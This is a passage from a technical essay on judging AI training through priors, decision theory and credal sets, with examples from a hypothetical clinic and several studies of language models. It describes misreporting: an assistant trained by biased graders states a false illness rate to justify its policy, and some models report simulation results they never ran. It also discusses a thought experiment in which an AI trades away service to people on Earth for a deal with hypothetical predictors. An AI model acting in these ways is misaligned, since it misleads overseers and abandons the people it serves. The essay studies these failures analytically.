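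If designers want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent, Oesterheld advises having the overseer assign rewards before she makes new observations of the world. Her rewards will then be less accurate, which may slow learning. If she instead bases rewards on both the action and its results, the designers need to make sure that she and the agent follow the same decision theory.

Oesterheld's analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and it assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. So in counterfactual mugging, she knows that the coin landed tails, and whichever of the two theories she holds, she gives −100 for paying and 0 for refusing. To reward paying, she would have to score the whole policy as it looked before the toss, which gives paying 4,950. His model allows this, because the "action" can be a choice of policy. But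 people who grade an AI's answers usually read the situation first and then ask which answer was best in it, which is updated evaluation even if they never see what the answer led to.

### Preferences in training or afterwards

A reward combines how likely outcomes are with how much they matter. Designers could instead train a model only to predict and apply preferences to its predictions later. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks which is better.

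At the clinic, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 2/7. The designers could train a model to report that probability and let the doctor apply the threshold. Or they could weight errors on ill and healthy patients by how bad they are, 10 to 4, during training and have the doctor treat whenever the model's score is above one half. If learning took no resources, both methods would give the same treatments.

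Models can learn only so much, because data and computing power are limited and designers deliberately penalise complexity. Gans shows that under certain conditions, building in preferences weakens the incentive for a model to learn to tell cases apart, so its estimates bunch around the average. Suppose the neutral model sorts patients into two equal groups with probabilities of illness of 0.05 and 0.35. Treating only the second group is worth ½ × (3.5 − 2.6) = 0.45 per patient. If the model with built-in preferences learns only enough to sort them into groups at 0.15 and 0.25, neither group reaches the treatment threshold of 2/7, so the doctor treats nobody and scores 0. Adjusting the threshold later can't recover the original two groups.

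Gans proves that training without preferences does at least as well for every expected-utility decision about the same yes-or-no outcome, given three main conditions:

- Training settles on the predictions that best trade off the expected loss against the cost of learning.
- As the designers build in more preferences, extra information lowers the training loss by less.
- One of the two trained models is at least as informative as the other, in the sense that its probabilities have the same average but are more spread out.

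The second condition can fail just because the weights are too large. For the usual weighted loss, it holds if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 0.4 satisfy it, but weights of 10 and 4 don't, even though their ratio is the same. Increasing both weights by the same factor makes errors matter more relative to the penalty for learning, so the model may learn more instead of less.

People must also use the predictions well. Gans cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI assessments with less accurate judgments. If working with probabilities takes enough effort, a cruder model with the preferences built in can serve people better. The result also takes the outcome's probability as given, whereas a predictor's behaviour would change with the threshold the doctor used. The case for separate training is fairly strong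 for a problem like the clinic's, and training separately lets an evaluator rescore the system when preferences change.

### How language models answer Newcomb-like problems

Language models go through several kinds of training, so researchers have also tested their choices directly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. A causal reasoner who regards similarity as mere correlation defects at every level, while an evidential reasoner cooperates once similarity is high enough.

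With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When similarity was mentioned, six of the nine models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a similarity of 80%, but never above that. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

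The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom the total for both players. At high similarity, up to 96% of this reasoning contained "superrational" arguments, which hold that similar reasoners will reach the same decision. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

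It is less clear that the models understood what the similarity score meant. Some cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models which test the score came from, including tests that compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the coin and die scores as uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had stopped cooperating at the highest scores, now cooperated more as the score rose. When the models played each other with real scores computed from their answers to moral questions, they achieved about 72% of the best possible welfare. They almost always defected when the scores came from a difficult exam, on which their answers differed widely.

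These experiments test whether models treat another player's choice as linked to their own. They don't test whether a model keeps to its prior, because an evidential reasoner who cooperates with a copy still refuses to pay after tails. A model may also have learned its answers from the many discussions of these problems in its training text, so the answers are weak evidence about what its rewards encouraged.

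### Checking a training set-up

An evaluator can start by listing everything in training that responds to the model's policy as well as to its actions, such as simulators and opponents that run the model, and people who know its reputation. The evaluator should then find out whether the training software credits the model for each response.

The most direct test is to fix the policy at different settings and compare average returns. In counterfactual mugging, agents that pay 40% and 60% of the time average 1,980 and 2,970. With 10,000 games each, the difference of 990 has a standard error of about 61, so the evaluator can be confident that paying more often raises the return. If the training update lowers the probability of paying, it is rewarding updated evaluation. This test works even when nobody knows how the predictor operates.

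The comparison has to last long enough for others to respond. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that alternates at random between careful and aggressive days. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so the test favours careful driving. If such cars are instead always careful and other drivers learn this, some cut in front of them, and journeys take longer. To measure a careful policy's effect, the evaluator needs to run it consistently where other drivers can learn about it.

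If people or another model assign the rewards, the evaluator should record what they knew at the time, including the agent's observations and any results. The evaluator should also have them score the same policy before and after they learn how the coin landed. If they score paying high before they learn the result and low after they learn it was tails, the training signal depends on when they grade.

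If a predictor was trained with built-in preferences, the evaluator can train a neutral version, calibrate both, and compare how widely their probabilities spread. Gans suggests taking a range of cutoffs and measuring the average amount by which each model's predictions exceed each cutoff. If his explanation is right, the neutral model's average is at least as high at every cutoff.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) provides an open-source library of test environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. An evaluator can test a training method in these environments before using it on a system whose real surroundings may do the same.

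## Finding a usable prior when training produced the agent's beliefs

An engineer who installs a prior of 0.9 in the clinic's assistant can replace it with another, but nobody can do this with a neural network. Before training, the network's weights are random and it has no beliefs about patients or anything else, so there are no earlier beliefs for an evaluator to recover. Training then shapes both what it knows and how it behaves by adjusting the same weights, so its present beliefs come from the process that the evaluator wants to judge.

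Suppose the people who grade the assistant in training prefer action, and reward treatment whether or not the patient is ill. The assistant learns to treat everybody. It also has to give reasons, so it learns to say that 80% of patients are ill, although the true figure is 20%. At the 80% rate, treating everybody scores 7.2 per patient and treating only those who test positive scores 7.04, so the assistant's policy looks optimal by its own prior. At the true rate, treating everybody scores −1.2. An evaluator always has to assess an agent's prior, but here the same mistake by the graders produced both the policy and the beliefs used to justify it. Asking the assistant what it would have believed before the grading doesn't help much, because its answer comes from the weights that the grading changed.

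The evaluator therefore has to get a prior from somewhere else. That prior should give probabilities for whatever the evaluator needs to ask about, include enough knowledge of the world to make those probabilities sensible, and depend as little as possible on the training being judged.

### Priors that know too much or too little

A prior that already contains the facts leaves no uncertainty about them. This was the problem with the AI that started up with a million digits of π in memory, and it also happens with ordinary facts. Suppose an evaluator asks whether the clinic was right last year to treat patients who tested positive, and takes the probabilities from a model whose training text included last year's medical records. The model gives each patient a probability of illness near 0 or 1. Under that prior, the best policy treats exactly the ill patients and scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. Treating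 patients who tested positive scores 1.16 and looks like a poor policy, although it was the best one possible with the test results. Researchers who use language models for forecasting call this lookahead bias.

At the other extreme is a prior with no information about our world in particular. The best-known one is Solomonoff's, which covers every computer program that could have produced the agent's observations and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times its weight. Mathematicians call such a prior P universal because for every computable prior Q there is a constant c above zero such that

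P(x) ≥ c Q(x) for every series of data x

Since c doesn't depend on the data, an agent that starts with P and conditions on enough observations will eventually predict about as well as one that started with Q. But this guarantee doesn't help an updateless agent, because it chooses its policy using the weights it had before any observations.

*Policy Alignment* warns that some world with a shorter program than ours might contain predictors who propose a bargain in which the AI serves their values in most worlds, including on Earth, and they serve its values in theirs. Suppose their program is ten bits shorter, which gives their world 1,024 times Earth's weight. If serving people on Earth is worth 1 and the predictors offer only 0.01, the bargain scores 10.24 against 1, so the AI accepts it and stops serving people on Earth. Demski doesn't find this story very probable, but he thinks it quite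 plausible that some strange worlds outweigh ours. In the earlier Lizard World example, someone could blame the designers for giving the lizards too much probability, but here the weights follow from the lengths of the programs.

A very bare prior may also be unable to represent the problem. An agent can't see why it should leave half the money in a box if its beliefs don't connect its policy with what the predictor does. The task is to construct something in between, which Demski calls a "thin prior". It has to leave out the fact that would settle the decision but keep enough structure to work out the consequences of each policy.

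In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) tries to get a usable prior from the early beliefs of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. He runs the inductor for a short time f(n) and uses its beliefs at that point to choose a policy. The policy can then draw on the beliefs the inductor reaches by the much later time n. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to calculate by time f(n).

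Another of his examples concerns an agent's own existence. A creator wants flowers planted, and runs an agent only if she can tell from its code that it will plant them. Existing is worth 10 to the agent, and planting lowers its score by 1. If its early beliefs leave open whether it exists, a policy of planting scores 9 and a policy of refusing scores 0. If its prior already includes the fact that it exists, planting only lowers its score, so it refuses, and the creator never runs it.

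Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on when to stop. Beliefs taken too late already contain the information the agent should have set aside, and beliefs taken too early are chaotic. Richard Ngo suggested using the beliefs from a still earlier stage to choose how to use the early ones. Martín Soto answered that extra stages protect against using too much information only by giving more power to beliefs based on too little. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent would already have to know which information it wants to use, and it can find that out only by thinking hard or being lucky. Soto concluded that people have to start from the human prior and the situations that actually come up.

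An evaluator judging a particular policy doesn't need a general theory of thin priors if they can list which facts the prior keeps and which it leaves out. At the clinic, a thin prior keeps the rate of illness and the test's error rates, and leaves out which patients turned out to be ill.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the prior

An evaluator may not be able to work out the agent's prior from its choices. The table shows two assistants that would make the same choices for different reasons. Both assign a value of 0 to leaving a patient alone.

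| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of illness | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Utility of treating an ill patient | +10 | +2.5 |
| Utility of treating a healthy patient | −4 | −16 |
| Score of "treat everybody" | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Score of "treat if positive" | +1.16 | +1.16 |
| Score of "treat if negative" | −2.36 | −2.36 |

The scores depend only on the products of probability and utility. In both columns, the product is 2 for ill patients and −3.2 for healthy patients. A different test would multiply these products by different error rates, but the rates would be the same for both assistants, so no series of test results could make them act differently from each other.

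Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker found a related result for agents that give probabilities to their own acts as well as to states of the world. Let P(X) be the probability of a proposition X and V(X) the expected utility if X is true, on a scale where the average over all possibilities is 0. Choose a number c small enough that 1 + cV(X) is always positive, and define

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cV(X))  V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

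P′ is also a probability distribution, and V′ ranks propositions in the same order as V, so an agent with P′ and V′ ranks all its acts as before. For example, if two states are equally likely and worth +1 and −1, setting c to ½ gives them probabilities of ¾ and ¼ and utilities of +⅔ and −2. *Policy Alignment* gives the example of an agent that wants to maximise love and appears to ignore evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think it extremely unlikely that love isn't real, or it may not care what happens in that case.

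The ambiguity causes mistakes only when an evaluator takes the prior from one pair and the utilities from another. Combining B's probability of 0.8 with A's utilities makes "treat everybody" the best policy, which neither assistant would choose. An evaluator who wants the probability alone has to determine the utilities some other way or ask the agent for its probabilities directly. Offering the agent bets reveals its probabilities only if the winnings are worth the same to it whether or not the patient is ill.

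### Candidates for the prior

| Candidate | Can an evaluator query it? | Does it know enough? | Is it independent of the training judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network's bias | No | No | Mostly |
| Pretrained model before fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, and often too much | Of fine-tuning only |
| Model limited to data before a date | Yes | Depends on how much text survives | Yes, if its developers trained it separately |
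| Designer's recorded beliefs | Only on the recorded questions | On those questions | Yes, if the record came first |
| Prior that people endorse | In principle | In principle | Partly, since models help to build it |

When a network's weights are drawn at random many times, the resulting functions from inputs to outputs tend to be simple more often than complicated, so an architecture has a prior of a sort before it has seen any data. But a distribution over such functions doesn't give the probability of an event such as an epidemic, and it may not match people's priors. Beth Barnes gives an example of a mismatch in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. A network learns dog breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. Two rules fit the labels equally well: huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or huskies are the dogs in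 photographs with a lot of white in the lower half. Conditioning on more photographs of the same kind leaves the odds between the rules unchanged, because both predict every label. So a person who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the sensible rule and a network that starts at even odds both keep their original odds, and the network may then fail to recognise a husky on grass.

The pretrained model is more convenient. It has learned to predict text but has not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant, so the graders in the clinic example had no influence on it. But it can't provide an independent check on pretraining, and its data cover events up to the day they end. It also predicts how a text will continue, which isn't always what is most likely to be true. A prompt that reads like a hospital's annual report may yield a different estimate of the illness rate from one that reads like the opening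 of a thriller.

The designer's recorded beliefs have the opposite strengths. If the company writes down 0.2 before training starts, training can't alter the record. But the record covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, and a designer who adds to it later has already seen how the model turned out. This is enough for the clinic's policy, whose score depends on one uncertain number, but a general assistant would need more entries than anyone could write.

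### Models that stop at a date

Developers can avoid lookahead bias by training a separate model only on text from before a chosen date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of chat models built this way, with fixed, public weights. An evaluator could pick one whose cutoff falls just before the AI's training began. It would probably know much less than the AI, because the cutoff limits how much text is available. The largest models in the existing series with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024 have 4 billion parameters, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026).

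Models with much earlier cutoffs show how hard it is to keep out later information. Luo and colleagues trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913 and asked it about 1,744 historical events from before and after its cutoff. They also tested other historical models, including a 13-billion-parameter model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, presented in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). The strict standard required an answer to give the right year and real information about the event, while the relaxed standard required only the information.

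| Model after fine-tuning | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 model, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie, 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM, 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows why low leakage means little by itself. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of the future, but it could hardly recall anything about the past either. The percentages may also be too high or too low, because a modern model chose the events from those it knew and graded the answers.

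Modern text can leak into a date-limited model's training data through cataloguing errors. Library records sometimes date a journal by the year its first volume appeared, so later volumes pass the filter. Luo and colleagues traced their model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this mistake. Fine-tuning can also bring in modern influence. Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by accepting only answers whose words appear in the historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words. An evaluator should check in particular whether the AI under judgment, or a closely related model, graded the date-limited model's answers, because the date-limited model would then no longer be independent.

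### A prior that people endorse

Paul Christiano proposed to build a prior that people would accept as their own, and called the method "learning the prior". As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, he was concerned about questions whose answers people can't check. Developers can't directly reward correct answers to such questions, so a network's own biases have more influence over what it learns to say. It might give the answer a person would give, even when it has learned enough to know better. Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, describes a simplified version under the name imitative generalisation:

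1. People have labelled examples D, such as the photographs of huskies on snow, and want labels for a different set D′, where some huskies stand on grass.
2. A computer searches for a body of background claims z, such as written instructions for recognising each breed. It looks for the z that maximises log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z), where the sum runs over the examples (x, y) in D. P_H(z) is how plausible people find the claims, and P_H(y | x, z) is how likely they think label y is for photograph x if the claims are true.
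3. People use the best z to label a random sample from D′.
4. A model learns to imitate these labels, and then labels the rest.

Other models learn to imitate people's judgments in the second step, so the search can cover far more candidates than people could read. Suppose both husky rules predict every label with certainty, and people give the sensible rule a probability of 0.1 and the white-pixel rule 0.0001. The log probabilities of the labels sum to zero for both rules, so the sensible rule scores higher on its prior alone, with a natural log of −2.3 compared with −9.2 for the white-pixel rule.

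This is close to conditioning. Let z be a probability distribution over hypotheses h. If we replace the sum with the average of log P(D | h) under z, and log P_H(z) with minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of z from the human prior, which measures how far z has moved from that prior, then the z that maximises the total is exactly the human posterior given D. An evaluator using the method could therefore choose the evaluation date by choosing D. With no data the result is the human prior, and with data up to the start of training it is what people would have believed at that date if they could have taken it all in.

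Nobody yet knows how to do this for difficult subjects, and Barnes describes it as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is slow because there is no gradient to follow, and some knowledge may not fit into words. A text containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and it is unclear what instructions would help a person predict how proteins fold. Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, so that people can rely on a "pointy ears" detector without understanding every calculation inside it. But the notes might be wrong. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on D, so people would have to notice that it fires without any ears, tail or fur, and rate the annotated network implausible.

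The method also seems to bring back the original problem, since a network that imitates people has a bias of its own. Christiano answers that the network never has to generalise to a new kind of question. People answer a random sample from the same pool of questions that the network will later face, so its average error should be small. A small average error still allows rare disasters. Suppose people check N answers and the network then gives 10N more. If it answers disastrously once in 10N times on average, it has about a 90% chance of getting through the checks without a disaster and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards.

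### Whether language models' probabilities can serve

A pretrained or date-limited model can supply a prior only if its probabilities are consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested this by treating a model's probabilities as betting odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated numbers. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to its falling in either, when the two add up to 0.7833. A bettor who splits a total stake of 1 equally among three bets, buying each of the two ranges and selling the combined range, makes a certain profit of about 0.011.

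Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about next-day returns for 100 combinations of stock and date, putting each question in a separate session. The largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts averaged 0.002 per unit staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Forecasts were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when they named the company and included a news headline. Irrelevant details could multiply the incoherence by ten. The prior an evaluator gets from a model thus depends partly on how the evaluator asks.

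A model's probabilities are more coherent when the evaluator asks for them all in one conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked whether three models gave the same probability to two descriptions of one event, never rated a broader event less likely than a narrower one, and gave mutually exclusive and exhaustive events probabilities that sum to one. In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B, probably because a model can fit its later answers to its earlier ones. If so, it would be misleading to say that the evaluator had found a coherent prior inside the model, since the first answers may determine the rest. Asking the questions in several orders would show how much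 the first answers affect the later ones.

Coherent probabilities must also change correctly when evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested pretrained models from five families, before any fine-tuning, and found that larger and more capable ones came closer to Bayes' rule. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a check that can be run without knowing the correct answer. It tests whether a model's successive predictions satisfy the martingale property as the model generates answers. The property is that a Bayesian's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. In the clinic example, 0.34 × 0.53 + 0.66 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2, which is the prior.

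Filbry and colleagues gave models two tasks. In a game of twenty questions about animals, they compared a model's final probabilities with those implied by its own answers about each question. In the other task, the model had to identify an invented protein from experiments, after being told the prior and exactly how the experiments worked. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models soon drifted far from Bayes' rule. The probability they gave to the right answer ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models got the simpler protein problems almost exactly right, and one stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

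Harder protein problems had no exact formula and needed simulation. Models recognised this, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it came close to the correct answer. Newer models may do better.

These results are more encouraging about models' calculations than about their priors. In the protein task, Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior. An evaluator can do the same, taking the prior from the designer's records or from background claims that people have approved, and let the model work out what follows. If the model has to supply the prior itself, coherence alone can't show that the prior is usable. The assistant that believes 80% of patients are ill may be perfectly coherent and update without error.

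Calibration has to be checked against real outcomes, and fine-tuning can change it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was worse after post-training. This result from one older model is weak evidence about current models. An evaluator with access to both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model can give them several hundred patient cases whose results neither has seen, ask for the probability that each patient is ill, and compare the answers with what doctors later found. If 20% of the patients were ill, and the pretrained model's answers averaged 0.21 while the fine-tuned model's averaged 0.8, then fine-tuning has probably distorted the stated probabilities, and they shouldn't be used to judge the policy that the same fine-tuning produced.

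The evaluator doesn't need to decide which candidate prior is best if they all lead to the same policy. Suppose the company recorded 0.2 before training and the pretrained model gives between 0.12 and 0.3 depending on the wording. All of these priors fall between the thresholds for "treat if positive", so they lead to that policy. But if a date-limited model gives 0.05, that prior leads to a different policy. The evaluator then has to find a reason to trust one source over the others, or judge the policy by several priors at once.

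## Judging with a set of priors when no single one can be defended

The clinic's candidate priors run from 0.05 to 0.3, and the evaluator may have no good reason to trust one more than the others. She can keep the whole set C and score each policy under whichever prior in C is worst for it:

V_C(π) = min V_p(π), taken over every p in C

Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that it follows from natural axioms on preferences. The set C is usually convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of priors a credal set.

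The worst case depends on what the evaluator's scale counts. So far, the clinic's scale has counted only what treatment adds, so leaving a patient untreated was worth 0 even if the patient was ill. The evaluator could instead count regret, the shortfall from what a doctor who knew the patient's condition would have achieved. Regret is 10 for each ill patient left untreated and 4 for each healthy patient treated. The two scales rank the policies the same way under any single prior, but differently when the policies are judged by their worst case over the set from 0.05 to 0.3.

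| Policy | Worst expected utility | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 3 |
| Treat if positive | −0.31 | 0.86 |
| Treat everybody | −3.3 | 3.8 |

On the first scale, the policy of treating nobody wins because its score was set to zero under every prior. If leaving ill people untreated is a harm, the second scale is fairer. An evaluator who reports a worst case should therefore say what she counted as zero.

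### The three-colour urn

With a single prior, the evaluation date matters only in special circumstances, such as when a predictor responds to the agent's policy, but with a set of priors it can matter even in a simple bet. The standard example uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on black or red and wins 1 if the colour is right.

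The agent is in effect choosing between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow". Let β be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. In advance, "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever β is. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − β, which is 1/3 at worst, so the agent plans to bet on black.

Then it hears "not yellow" and updates every prior in the set. The probability of black becomes β/(1/3 + β), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. Betting on black now has a worst case of 0 and betting on red has a worst case of 1/3, so the agent switches to red. (Tossing a coin between them would guarantee 1/2, but in advance that policy also scores only 1/2.)

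The plan looked safe because a shortage of black balls would mean more yellow ones. Once yellow is ruled out, nothing makes up for the shortage. The proof that judging before training agrees with judging at deployment added up the scores for each observation. This no longer works because the worst prior for a whole policy may not be the worst prior after each observation.

An agent that foresees the switch would rather not hear the news. Choosing before the news guarantees it 2/3, while hearing the news leads it to follow a policy that scores 1/3, so it would give up as much as 1/3 to avoid hearing it. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives this aversion to information as one reason to want dynamic consistency.

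They also consider a second version in which a yellow ball pays nothing. In advance, betting on red guarantees 1/3 and betting on black guarantees 0, so the agent plans to bet on red. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, its remaining choice is the same in both versions. An agent that considers only what can still happen must pick the same colour in both, which breaks one of its two plans. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) describe a general dilemma in which people who dislike unknown probabilities must usually give up either dynamic consistency or the practice of ignoring branches that didn't happen. In their experiment with a similar urn, most subjects who were neutral about unknown probabilities kept to both principles. Hill (2020) argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly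 and that a better version removes the dilemma.

### Ways to avoid the reversal

Of the three remedies, one changes the set of priors, one changes how the agent updates it, and one changes what the agent carries forward. The table gives the worst-case scores for the version in which yellow pays 1.

| Method | Black, in advance | Red, in advance | Black, after "not yellow" | Red, after "not yellow" |
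|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update every prior | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Enlarge the set first | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Update only priors that support the plan | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Carry the value of the yellow branch | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) proves that an agent that judges by the worst case at every date is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is "rectangular" and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if any beliefs it allows about the next piece of news can be combined with any beliefs it allows about what follows. In the urn, the probability of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. Both depend on β, so in the original set each value of one fixes the value of the other, whereas a rectangular set must include every combination.

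One combination gives yellow probability 0 and red, given "not yellow", probability 1, so all 90 balls would be red, although the agent knows that only 30 are. Under that prior a bet on "black or yellow" is worthless, so the agent now plans to bet on red and keeps to its plan. Enlarging the set has made the agent consistent by reversing its original preference. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback, and they distinguish the set of models an agent considers possible from the set it uses to make decisions, which also reflects backward reasoning from later choices.

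Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn. If the news were "red" or "not red", the original set would already be rectangular. An evaluator therefore needs to know which observations the agent will receive, and in what order, to build such a set. The method works best when people state their uncertainty one step at a time. In an example from *Recursive multiple-priors*, a quantity goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the agent knows only that the probability of going up lies within an interval. Any such one-step intervals produce exactly one rectangular set, and nothing in the example makes the resulting choices look odd.

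Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors but update only some of them. After "not yellow", an agent that planned to bet on black can keep the priors under which black is at least as likely as red. The probability of black then ranges from 1/2 to 2/3, and black remains the better bet. In the version where yellow pays nothing, the agent planned to bet on red and keeps the priors under which red is at least as likely as black. Its beliefs about the ball's colour therefore depend on which bet it planned to make.

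The agent can't always avoid this by keeping only the prior that makes red and black equally likely, even though that prior supports both plans. Suppose a third option pays 0.6 if the ball is red or black and leaves the payoff for yellow unchanged. In advance it scores 0.6 where yellow pays 1 and 0.2 where yellow pays nothing, so neither plan changes. To reject it after "not yellow", the agent must give black a probability of at least 0.6 in one version and red a probability of at least 0.6 in the other. No single set of beliefs can do both. Hanany and Klibanoff also show that their approach can't be made much stricter. For example, no rule of this general kind always preserves the agent's ranking of the options it didn't choose.

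Infra-Bayesianism comes from the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda for AI alignment. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces it through convex sets of distributions and a worst-case decision rule. The theory is meant for agents that can't model the whole world accurately. For instance, such an agent can adopt the hypothesis that every second digit in a sequence comes from a fair coin and make no claim about the other digits.

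*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains that the framework adds an offset to each probability measure. When evidence arrives, the offset stores the value the agent expected from the branches that the evidence ruled out. After "not yellow", the prior with a given β turns into a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of β on black and an offset of 2/3 − β for the yellow branch. The two bets score

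black: β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3
red: 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β

The worst cases are still 2/3 and 1/3, so the agent bets on black as planned. If yellow pays nothing, the offset is 0 and the agent bets on red, again as planned. The full rule also shifts and rescales these numbers without changing their order.

To do this, the agent has to remember what it would have received in branches it now knows didn't happen. Anyone who thinks paying after tails in counterfactual mugging is a mistake will probably object to this too.

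A more practical worry is that a worst-case agent will use all its resources to guard against disasters. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid the simplest form of this problem by giving ordinary probabilities to several sets. Suppose an agent gives 5% probability to a set in which anything could happen, whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same worst case there, so the 5% doesn't affect the agent's choice. It does affect the choice if some precaution would limit the damage, and the agent may then devote a lot of resources to that precaution.

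### Choosing treatments before or after the data

The date can also matter at the clinic if the doctor can randomise. Suppose she wants to minimise her worst-case expected regret. If she chooses in advance, her best policy is to treat every patient who tests positive, which has a worst case of 0.86, and randomising doesn't lower it. Once a patient has tested positive, the probability of illness lies between 0.19 and 0.66. Treating for certain then has a worst case of 3.23, and not treating has a worst case of 6.59. If she treats with probability 5/7, her expected regret is about 2.86 whatever the probability of illness. A doctor who decides at this point therefore leaves two in seven positive patients untreated on average. Judged in advance, that policy has a worst case of 1.47, compared with 0.86 for treating them all.

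*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) finds that such disagreement is normal in a class of treatment problems. In its leading example, a policy maker has the results of a trial, but the treatment's effect in the population she serves may differ from its effect in the trial by up to k. She gives equal probability to the true effect in the trial being m or −m, and considers every possible prior about the difference between the two effects.

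Take k = 1, m = 0.5 and a trial estimate with a standard error of 1. The best rule before seeing the estimate is to treat everybody if it is positive and nobody if it is negative. The best rule after seeing it is to treat 75% of people if it is positive and 25% if it is negative. When randomising is allowed, the two rules agree only if m is at least k, in which case the sign of the effect in the trial determines its sign in the population.

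Without randomising, the rule chosen in advance and the rule chosen after the data agree more often, and in this example both treat everybody after a positive estimate. But a larger trial can make them disagree. If it reduces the standard error to 0.5, the rule chosen after the data still switches at zero, while the best simple cutoff chosen in advance is about 0.16 above or below zero.

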